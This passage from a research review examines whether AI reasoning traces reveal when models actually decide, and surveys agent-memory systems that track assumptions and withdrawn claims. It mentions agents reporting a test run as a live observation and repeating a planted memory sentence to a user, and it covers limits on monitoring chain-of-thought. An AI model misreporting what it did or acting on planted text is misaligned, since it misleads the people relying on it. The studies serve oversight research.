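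The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without further training.

On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before Gemini could predict the model's choice from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

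To measure this difference, Boppana and colleagues divided each trace into 20 equal parts and compared how steeply the probe's and Gemini's accuracy curves rose. If a probe is right from the start, its curve is nearly flat while Gemini's climbs, so the slopes differ greatly. A difference near 0 means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model forms it.

| Model and test | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answer compared with Gemini |
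|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer it already has, and they call the reasoning on hard questions genuine. This distinction fits DeepSeek-R1 well, but for GPT-OSS about half of the gap remained on the hard questions. A constant gap also doesn't affect the score. If a probe were always 20 percentage points ahead of Gemini, the slopes would match and the score would be 0.

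Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces differ in whether the probe's answer changed as the model reasoned. The first question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe had more than 90 percent confidence in option B before the model had written anything, and that confidence did not change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The second question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The model first leaned toward the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

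A probe that read a single token's activations predicted the answer only 31.9 percent of the time, slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. A probe that learned which tokens in the trace to weight most heavily was right 88.0 percent of the time. Information about the answer therefore seems to be concentrated at particular tokens, and researchers who used only the simpler probe could have concluded that the model hadn't decided.

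Smaller models seemed to depend more on their reasoning, and may have to work out answers that a large model can recall. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

### Whether reversals show real doubt

Models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", and Boppana and colleagues checked whether these reversals reflect changes inside the model. They had Gemini label every step in which the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. They then identified the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout, which made up 215 of 522 traces for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux.

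These confident traces had 0.020 reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. At these rates, a 50-step trace would contain about one reversal if the model was confident throughout, and about two otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

According to the paper's abstract, reversals appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but these figures support a weaker claim. If both groups of traces were equally long, about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's reversals would come from traces in which the probe's reading never wavered. The comparison group is also broader than the abstract suggests, because it would include a trace with confidence held steady at 80 percent, which has no large shift.

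The timing of individual reversals was even less consistent. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as in other stretches, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after large shifts. The results also changed substantially when the researchers varied the number of steps or the size of shift that counted as large. A trace full of reversals is some evidence that the model was unsure, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that the model is changing its mind at that moment. Similarly, hedges predict errors across whole traces better than they match confidence in single steps.

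### Two ways to date a decision

Two other studies try to find where the model decides. Both force an answer after every sentence. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places the decision at the last change of answer, while *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) places it at the largest one-sentence jump in confidence. The two methods disagree on the following invented trace.

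| Sentences written | Forced answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 35% |
| 1 | B | 40% |
| 2 | B | 45% |
| 3 | B | 90% |
| 4 | B | 92% |
| 5 | B | 93% |

Datta and colleagues would place the model's decision at sentence 1, because its answer never changed after that. Scalena and colleagues would place it at sentence 3, where confidence doubled. If sentence 2 is "Maybe it's B", that sentence comes after the decision by the first method but before the decision by the second.

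Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. Forced answers often switched to another option for a sentence or two and then switched back, so the researchers also calculated smoothed results, which count a new answer only if it lasts for several sentences. The table gives the smoothed results for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
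|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 | 43.1% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 44.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 856 | 56.6% |

Overall, the answer changed in 32 percent of cases, and an average of 760 tokens followed the last change. The token counts evidently cover only traces in which the answer changed, since the tool-choice share would otherwise be close to 100 percent. The 856 tokens for tool choice therefore come from about a dozen of 1,000 traces, and they raise the overall average.

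Tool choice is the task most like the migration agent's work. The model had to choose one tool from a list, and it almost always chose the one it would have picked without reasoning. If this holds for real jobs, the agent may have chosen between listing the live columns and running the script before it wrote about either. The tools in this test took no arguments and the model made only one choice, so the pattern could be quite different in a long job with surprising results along the way.

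A model can keep the same answer throughout its reasoning and still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the model answered only 5.2 percent of questions correctly, yet its answer never changed in 39.2 percent of traces, even before smoothing.

Reasoning still improved accuracy. When Datta and colleagues removed all of it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the mathematics problems. Stopping the reasoning when a probe indicated that the answer had settled saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

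Scalena and colleagues studied only traces in which the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least half. In those from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, confidence usually stayed low and then jumped. The largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest.

Before that jump, models often went through other answers, which Scalena and colleagues call "mid-guesses". On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS's mid-guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly passed through the same mid-guesses, which suggests they aren't noise. Traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

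### Where the studies disagree

Boppana and colleagues found that performative reasoning depends on how hard the question is, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model matters more. Depending on the test, Gemma 4 reached its largest jump after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68 percent. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model can answer without reasoning, which removed many of the easy ones and probably explains part of the disagreement.

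The results on GPQA-Diamond look harder to reconcile. Boppana and colleagues found almost no gap for DeepSeek-R1, while Datta and colleagues found that 45.7 percent of the text came after the last change of answer, or 59.8 percent after smoothing. The models differed, but both findings could hold even for a single trace. Suppose a model works its way to B, writes "So it's B", and spends the second half of the trace checking. Gemini could identify the answer as early as the probe could, so Boppana and colleagues would count the reasoning as genuine. Datta and colleagues would count half of the trace as coming after the decision.

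Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the two kinds of timing more broadly, using nine models and seven tests. At each step, they estimated from the model's internal states the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58.0 percent of the mismatches their detectors found, the internal estimate had stabilised but the model kept writing.

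This method searches the text for the answer itself, so it would count "maybe it's B" as stating B, even though B is only a tentative assumption there. It also tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss a model that settles early on a wrong one.

### Tentative words after a settled answer

A model may still use tentative wording such as "maybe it's B" after it has settled on B. Scalena and colleagues tested this by counting sentences that opened with words such as "wait" or "but" before and after the largest jump in confidence. The words were about as common after the jump as before it, and no word's frequency shifted in the same direction across all three models.

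A model can also be fairly confident in a guess partway through its reasoning, state it without hedging, and later abandon it. A program that copies claims into an agent's notes therefore can't assume that the agent settled on an answer when it last hedged, or that its first unhedged statement is final.

Rechecking a settled answer is genuine if the text after the decision could still change the answer. Similarly, an engineer who is almost certain that a script works may still test it, and the test is genuine as long as a failure would change the plan.

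Scalena and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics by changing numbers in GPT-OSS's traces by up to 5. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the jump, the model kept its answer in 95 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent when they changed the same share before the jump. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 72 and 27 percent.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed the later numbers, the model could still read the intact earlier work, but when they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the jump, leaving nothing in the text to correct the damage. Still, heavy damage to the later text changed 28 percent of the answers, so that text had some effect. Li and colleagues got a clearer result when they replaced the text of steps that came after the answer had stabilised, which changed accuracy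 by only 0.2 percentage points.

Scalena and colleagues also warn that their test measures only the effect on the forced answer. Later reasoning might help a model judge how confident to be or prepare it for a follow-up question. The second half of the migration agent's trace might not change whether the agent starts at two o'clock, but it could still affect what the agent tells the engineer about the risks.

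### Supposing and believing inside the model

All these methods track which answer a model favours. An agent's designer would also like to know whether the model's activations differ between claims it is supposing and claims it believes. If they did, a program could mark assumptions that the text doesn't. The closest evidence comes from truth probes, which researchers train to tell true statements from false ones.

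Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied truth probes to models playing characters with outdated beliefs. When Llama 3.3 70B plays Darwin, for example, it will say that an invisible substance called the aether carries light waves. The researchers tested ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, and scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

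Prompting the model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's scores. The same was true of fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character, which raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The researchers then wrote one of these false beliefs as the model's answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model stood by the false beliefs 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for the character's true beliefs.

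More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.12, and after it the model defended the character's false beliefs 62.3 percent of the time. Behaviour and activations moved in the same direction, though not in proportion. The results suggest that a model can speak as if a false premise were true while its activations still represent it as false, which is roughly what an agent needs to do in a proof by contradiction.

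Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got a different result with the same Llama model. They implanted false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, either by prompting the model or by fine-tuning it on 40,000 invented documents. With either method, a standard truth probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. But the prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, while the fine-tuned ones usually kept it.

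The type of prompt may explain why the probes responded in one study and hardly at all in the other. Telling a model that it is Darwin gives it no reason to think that the aether exists. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts containing arguments for it. "Suppose the structures match" comes without an argument, so role-play is probably the closer comparison for this kind of assumption. Differences in the probes and how they were scored could also account for some of the gap.

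Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained the probe to tell true from false across these facts and others they had not implanted. They tested it each time on a topic left out of its training, and it identified most of the false implants but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers found that the probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent implanted falsehoods somewhat like hypotheticals. But they suspect that the probe instead exploited the invented documents' frequent use of words expressing surprise.

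This evidence is indirect. A character asserts its beliefs, whereas someone who supposes a claim derives consequences from it and then stops assuming it. Facts are implanted with persuasive prompts or extra training, and neither is present when an agent writes "suppose". The probes were also applied to isolated statements rather than steps in a reasoning trace.

The most serious problem is that a truth probe doesn't measure whether the agent has checked a claim. The live database probably does have the same structure as the test database, so a probe might score that claim as true whether the agent had checked it or only assumed it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or likely a statement is. If so, the probes would be little help in identifying plausible assumptions that the agent hasn't checked.

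A more direct test would keep the claim the same and vary its role. Researchers could collect traces in which a model supposes a claim, guesses it or reads it in a file, then train a probe to distinguish these cases and test it on new topics. They would have to exclude the introductory word from the probe's input, or the probe might just learn to detect "suppose". They could then alter the activations that the probe relies on to see whether the model starts to treat a supposition as a fact. They could also check whether the probe still classifies a consequence of the supposition as supposed ten sentences later.

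### The argument that reasoning is mainly latent

If models often reach an answer before they write it, the text may be the wrong place to study their reasoning. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should by default treat the sequence of internal states as the reasoning and the written trace as a partial view of it.

Wang compares this internal-state explanation with two others for why writing steps improves answers. The text itself may improve the answer, or writing may help only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. To support the internal-state explanation, Wang cites studies in which researchers could tell from activations whether an answer would be right before the text showed it, and others in which researchers improved a model's reasoning by adjusting internal features without asking for written steps.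 Extra computation alone doesn't explain why those particular features matter.

Wang also explains why most experiments can't settle the question. Asking a model to reason in writing adds both text and computation, so better answers could be due to either. Replacing the words with meaningless filler shows how much the extra computation helps, but not whether the rest of the benefit comes from the text or the internal states. Probes show that information appears early, but not that the model uses it. Even directly changing the internal states may alter how much computation the model does.

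A decisive experiment would distinguish between the three explanations. Wang proposes three interventions: changing the meaning of the text, changing the internal states, and adding computation alone. The experiment would compare each of the first two with a control that uses the same amount of computation but omits the meaningful change. The researchers would state in advance which result would count against which explanation.

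Wang's own experiments of this kind gave mixed results. With equal resources, methods that act on internal states did best on school mathematics, by 1.9 percentage points. Methods that rely on written steps did best on questions where the model had to write a plan for finding documents, by 2.3 points, and extra computation did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4 points. Wang therefore presents the latent view as a default with exceptions.

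The best reply is that on hard problems the text is part of the computation, because the model reads its earlier sentences as it writes the next ones. Scalena and colleagues found good evidence for this. When they altered numbers in the text, the answer often changed, even though the text stayed about the same length and the amount of computation hardly changed. If the text merely reported on hidden reasoning, altering it wouldn't have this effect. DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA-Diamond are also consistent with this reply, since the answer became readable in the activations at about the same rate as in the text.

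Wang could respond that changing the numbers also changes the internal states the model computes from them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the text. That is a fair point about what reasoning consists of, but it matters less to someone supervising an agent. If changing "24" to "20" in the trace changes the decision, the number belongs in the decision's support set, regardless of what happens inside the model.

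The migration agent also needs facts that hidden reasoning can't supply, such as the live column list. Its activations can't contain the list until it runs a query or an engineer sends the list, and either way the list arrives as text that the engineer can also read. The model can still fail to use the list, and if its choice of tool is settled as early as in Datta and colleagues' test, it may already be committed to not requesting the list when its trace begins.

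## Systems that label tentative claims, and how they performed

Models often leave their assumptions unmarked and keep using claims they should have withdrawn, so researchers have built systems that help track which claims are assumptions and which have been withdrawn. An early one, BeliefBank, described by Nora Kassner and colleagues in 2021, stored a language model's yes-or-no answers to simple questions, along with its confidence in each. When stored answers broke a rule such as "every bird is an animal", a solver program flipped some of them, giving priority to those in which the model had less confidence.

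Current systems differ in how they handle unestablished claims and in whether a program or the model identifies them. A program can use a definite test, such as whether a tool returned a result. If the model identifies these claims, any assumption it fails to mark passes through to the rest of the system.

### Giving each claim a role

He and Yu (2026) argue in *Stored Is Not Supported* that an agent should not assert a claim merely because it is stored in memory. In their example, an agent reads a document in which someone has planted the sentence "The user prefers to make data public." When the agent condenses its notes, it copies the sentence into the user's profile. Weeks later it tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." Their design gives every stored claim one of nine roles, in three groups.

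| Group | Roles |
|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report |
| Derived | Calculation from other claims, interpretation of a memory, recorded belief |
| Unverified | The model's general knowledge, unchecked retrieved text, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis |

A new entry can't have a grounded role if any claim it depends on is unverified, so the migration agent couldn't turn its hypothesis that "the structures match" into an observation by summarising its notes. A signed message from the engineer could support "the engineer reported that the structures match", but not "the agent observed that the structures match". The rule covers only direct dependencies, so a designer would need another rule to stop a hypothesis from becoming an interpretation first and an observation later.

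The second part of the design checks each reply before the user sees it. The check covers statements about the agent, its user and their relationships, such as "I compared the two structures." A program splits the draft into claims and looks for current support for each one, then releases, rewords or blocks it. Where the policy requires two independent sources, two summaries of the same conversation count as one source.

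He and Yu tested this with 24 hand-written cases, 19 of which contained a statement the agent should not make without qualification. In one case, a simulation log appears as something the agent observed, much as the migration agent might report its test run as a result from the live system. They compared their rules with two simpler ones.

| Release rule | Unsafe statements released unqualified | Supported statements released |
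|---|---|---|
| Treat anything stored or generated as fact | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check a tag naming the source | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Use roles and check support | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The full system blocked 17 of the unsafe statements and replaced the other two with a notice that the records conflicted.

The perfect score shows only that the code follows its rules, because He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, assigned the roles themselves, and tested no language model. They also prove that the release check works, but the proof assumes that a program can find every relevant claim in a draft, which is hard in ordinary prose. For example, "Now that I've compared the structures, I'll start at two" presupposes the comparison, and He and Yu acknowledge that a program could miss such presuppositions.

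In a working system, a program could label a tool's output as an observation based on its source. A model would probably have to classify each sentence in the agent's own notes as an interpretation or a hypothesis. If it mislabeled a hypothesis as an interpretation, the rule against unverified claims would not be applied to it.

### Recording what a verdict rests on

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang and colleagues tested Tether, a memory that records the reasons behind its entries. After each session, a language model writes short records, such as "Library grouse v2 passed verification", and lists the exact versions of other objects that each verdict rests on. When the agent later needs a record, a program follows these links, which the agent doesn't see, through the whole store. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the verdict as unsettled.

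In the main test, users asked an agent to publish objects in three simulated fields: software, research and manufacturing. The agent could pay to check whether an object currently passed. Failures became known at least five sessions after the verdicts they undermined, and any notice of a failure named only the object that had failed. The middle column below covers objects that depended, directly or indirectly, on something that had failed. The last column covers all 2,903 objects.

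| Memory | Affected objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without reasons | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with every verdict unsettled after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe, mainly because the agent repeated most checks instead of relying on them. Tether was as safe as discarding every verdict, which requires 32 percent more checks, and it used 37 percent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

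Wang and colleagues found that an agent often acted on an outdated verdict even when it could also see the failure that undermined it. They looked at cases where the agent had only separate facts, saw an outdated verdict and decided without a check. The agent published 645 of 657 affected objects when its notes contained nothing about the failed object, and 199 of 318 when they contained a record about it.

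Letting the program withdraw verdicts also worked better than giving the agent the links to reason with. When the agent saw each verdict's upstream records, it published 2.6 percent of the affected objects and read 55 percent more text. When withdrawn verdicts were saved permanently as "unsettled", 2.0 percent were published, which was worse than when they were recalculated each time. The writer later read the saved values as if someone had stated them, and it did not record some new failures.

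In this system, a verification tool supplies the verdicts and the writer model the reasons. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same message as the request for the check, and the writer model recorded almost all of them. Wang and colleagues then moved some dependencies to a different session.

| When the user stated the dependency | Dependencies recorded | Affected objects published |
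|---|---|---|
| With the request for the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| One verification session earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions later | 65.8% | 22.1% |

Almost all of the harm came from missing links. When the chain was complete, the agent published one of 370 affected objects, but when a link was missing, it published 40 of 81. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent that must avoid even one bad publication should still check everything if the records may be incomplete.

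A weaker writer caused similar problems. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, Tether let through 30.1 percent of affected objects. The agent published nothing that the memory had marked as unsettled. In 210 of the 411 bad publications, the writer had missed a dependency. In the other 201, it had missed the failure itself, often because the user had mentioned the failure only in passing.

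Even the strongest results require someone to state every dependency in words. Wang and colleagues didn't test dependencies that the writer would have to infer, such as the migration agent's unstated assumption that the live database matches the test database.

### Auditing assumptions before answering

Other systems try to catch unsupported claims before the model answers. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) does this with three prompts. The first asks the model to list the assumptions needed to solve a problem, without solving it. The second asks it to label each one "supported" or "missing" using only the question and what clearly follows from it. The third asks for an answer based on the supported assumptions. If an important assumption is missing, the model should give a conditional answer or explain why it can't give an exact one.

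The migration agent should send its engineer a conditional answer when it can't read the live layout. However, the tests used three sets of school mathematics problems, which normally supply every fact the solver needs, so they barely measure how well the model handles missing facts.

With the audit, Mistral-7B answered 48, 64 and 74 percent of the three sets correctly, gains of 4 to 8 percent over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The paper's headline gains of up to 45 percent are over self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from 20 attempts. Self-consistency usually helps, but here it often did worse than a single attempt, so it is a weak baseline. Phi-3.5 Mini, a more capable model, gained very little from the audit.

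Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that if the audit is perfect, no unsupported premise can influence the answer. They assume that the last step depends only on the question and the supported premises. In practice, the prompt for that step also includes the missing premises, with their labels and an instruction not to use them. A model might still use one, just as models in other experiments kept using claims that a user had withdrawn.

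They also work out how much harm an imperfect audit can do. In slightly simplified notation, the increase in expected error is at most:

Σ βᵢuᵢ + Σ αᵢpᵢΔᵢ

For premise i, βᵢ is the chance that the audit passes the premise when it is unsupported, and uᵢ is the chance that the premise is unsupported and would affect the answer if passed. In the second sum, αᵢ is the chance that the audit rejects the premise when it is supported, pᵢ is the chance that the best answer needs the premise, and Δᵢ is the most that omitting the premise could increase the error.

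If a plan rests on three premises, each with β = 0.1, u = 0.2, α = 0.05, p = 1 and Δ = 0.4, each sum is 0.06, and the audit's mistakes could raise the error rate by up to 12 percentage points. The same model proposes the premises, audits them and answers, so a premise it wrongly takes for granted could easily pass all three steps. The formula also leaves out unlisted premises.

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a system for agents that audits the reasoning itself. The model first writes four versions of its reasoning under different instructions, such as to start from assumptions or from evidence. SAVER selects two that are sound enough to use and differ in structure. The model then looks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions and circular reasoning, and records the step where each occurs. It rewrites only the faulty steps and audits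 the result again, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the model had to find an arena's seating capacity. In one version of its reasoning, it guessed that similar arenas hold 3,500 to 4,000 people and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the repair replaced it with a sourced figure.

Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on six sets of questions and factual claims, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

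| Method | Correct answers | Faults per trace | Traces without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 1.98 | 24.9% |
| Debate between several model instances | 43.1% | 1.33 | 36.7% |
| SAVER without the audit | 43.8% | 1.37 | 42.7% |
| SAVER without repairs | 44.0% | 1.56 | 33.7% |
| SAVER | 43.7% | 0.37 | 81.4% |

The audit and repairs removed most of the faults but did not improve the answers. SAVER's advantage over ordinary reasoning probably comes from writing several versions and choosing between them, because the advantage remained when the researchers left out either the audit or the repairs.

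The fall in faults is also less impressive than it looks, because SAVER rewrites a trace until it passes an audit, and Yuan and colleagues counted faults with the same audit procedure. The study didn't have people check the repaired traces to see how many assumptions the audit had missed. It also didn't test long jobs, where a cleaner trace might help more by keeping bad claims out of memory.

### Keeping several possibilities open

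An agent that can't settle a question could store more than one answer. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. If the agent records "the service has failed", it will avoid the service and never find out that the cause was a temporary limit on requests. The paper's memory system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations with a score for each and shows them together when the agent needs them.

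The language model that reads each observation also judges how strongly the observation supports a conclusion. BeliefMem combines this support with the conclusion's current score by the same formula that Falkenhainer's system used for independent evidence. If the first timeout gives "the service has failed" a score of 0.7 and two more each add support of 0.7, the score rises to 0.91 and then 0.973. However, three timeouts in the same minute probably have one cause, so they aren't independent. The scores for rival explanations don't have to add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

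The scores are a poor record of how tentative a claim is. Every new conclusion, even a wild guess, starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25, however much evidence it had. The newest conclusion will therefore usually rank highest, much like in a memory that overwrites old entries, except that the agent can still see the alternatives.

BeliefMem did better on average than memories that store single conclusions. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, it scored 42.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 41.0 for Mem0, the best of the others. With GPT-4o, the scores were 42.9 and 39.7. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent using BeliefMem completed 58.7 percent of tasks, compared with 54.0 percent using the best single-conclusion memory and 22.4 percent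 without memory.

These differences may not come from keeping several possibilities open. When Liao and colleagues replaced the scored candidates with single conclusions, BeliefMem's LoCoMo score fell to 22.6. That is barely half of Mem0's score, so the replacement must have lacked something that other single-conclusion memories have. In a better test, false conclusions were planted in memory and the agent could gather further evidence. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a single-conclusion version did, which is the benefit expected from its design.

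Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested more directly whether updating beliefs helps. Singh's memory system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer. On three LoCoMo conversations, replacing these probabilities with a rule of using the latest statement did not reduce accuracy. Singh's explanation is that ordinary conversations rarely contain contradictory evidence of doubtful reliability. On a benchmark built around contradictions and outdated claims, Nous scored 100 when it had a reliability estimate for each observation. The latest-statement rule scored 67, and a language model that read the stored observations directly scored 90.

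Nous estimated reliability from the wording of each statement, so "I think" counted for less than a flat assertion. Hedges are poor markers because false statements can also be worded confidently. Nous gave one such statement a reliability of 0.96, and the migration agent's unhedged guess that "the structures match" would probably have scored high too. Singh's remedy is to score the source separately and use the lower of the two scores. If an unknown web page has a source score of 0.3, confident wording can't raise its claims above 0.3. A flood of planted false statements always succeeded against simpler memories but never succeeded with this rule in place.

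When the agent summarizes an untrusted claim, the claim could still be treated as trusted, because the agent counts as a trusted source. Preventing this requires tracking where each part of the summary came from, which Singh describes but did not build.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) carries uncertainty forward without putting it into words. When one step of an agent's work passes a question to the next, it includes a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a set of numbers taken from the model's hidden states. As new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the weights by multiplying each one by an exponential factor and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, if the candidates for a column's name are "last_name" at 70 percent and "surname" at 30 percent, evidence that adds 1.5 to the exponent for "surname" raises its weight to 66 percent.

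Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two models on four sets of questions. The first step received private evidence, and the next received only the handover and some public evidence. LProp scored highest in all eight combinations, though its lead varied widely. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 83.1 percent on yes-or-no questions, compared with 78.7 percent for the next best method, but on mathematics the scores were 89.5 and 89.2 percent. It was also the best at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

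The comparison included four other ways of tracking uncertainty, but not a memory that stores single conclusions. In a separate test, the second step recovered from fewer mistakes when the first step passed on only probabilities, or a short written summary.

The network learns its adjustments from questions with known answers, so LProp doesn't rely on the model's stated uncertainty. But it needs access to hidden states and must be trained separately for each model. An engineer can read the candidates and their weights but not the numbers that determine the revisions. The weights indicate which answer is probably right, but not whether anyone has checked it.

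### How people respond to hedges

Labels shown to a person help only if the person acts on them sensibly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a human "Helper" sees the target pattern and an AI "Worker" sees 24 similar pieces. If the Helper asks for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces match, the Worker has to ask which one or guess. It often guessed and then repeated the Helper's vague description, which hid the guess.

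The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked them, as if they were the Helper, whether the Worker had chosen the right piece and how they would respond. The moves were the same in every version, but the information about them differed:

- the Worker's original message
- the original message with a view of the Worker's board
- the original message with a precise description of the chosen piece
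- the description, with a hedge added to moves that the researchers knew were wrong
- the description, with a hedge added where the model's own uncertainty was high

With only the original message, people accepted 78 percent of the wrong moves and did no better than guessing at telling right moves from wrong ones. With the description and hedges on known errors, they accepted 36 percent of the wrong moves and 74 percent of the right ones, and detected errors about as well as people who could see the board.

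No real agent can identify in advance which of its moves are wrong. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance (a score of about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5), people deferred to them without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy.

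As instructions went from very detailed to vague, the model's uncertainty rose from the equivalent of a choice among three or four pieces to a choice among sixteen. But adding similar pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 percent while hardly changing the uncertainty. This is a bad sign for the migration agent, whose main risk is confusing the live database with a nearly identical test one.

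Poorly placed hedges become a bigger problem when most answers are right. If models hedged at the rates Sadi and colleagues found and one answer in ten were wrong, about four out of five hedges would fall on right answers. An engineer who checked only the hedged answers would still miss three-quarters of the errors.

Precise descriptions are useful even when the model can't detect its own mistakes. A Worker that reports exactly which piece it placed gives the Helper a chance to spot a wrong one, even if the Worker has no doubts. The migration agent can likewise report, "I have assumed that the live database has a last_name column", whether it is 60 or 99 percent confident.
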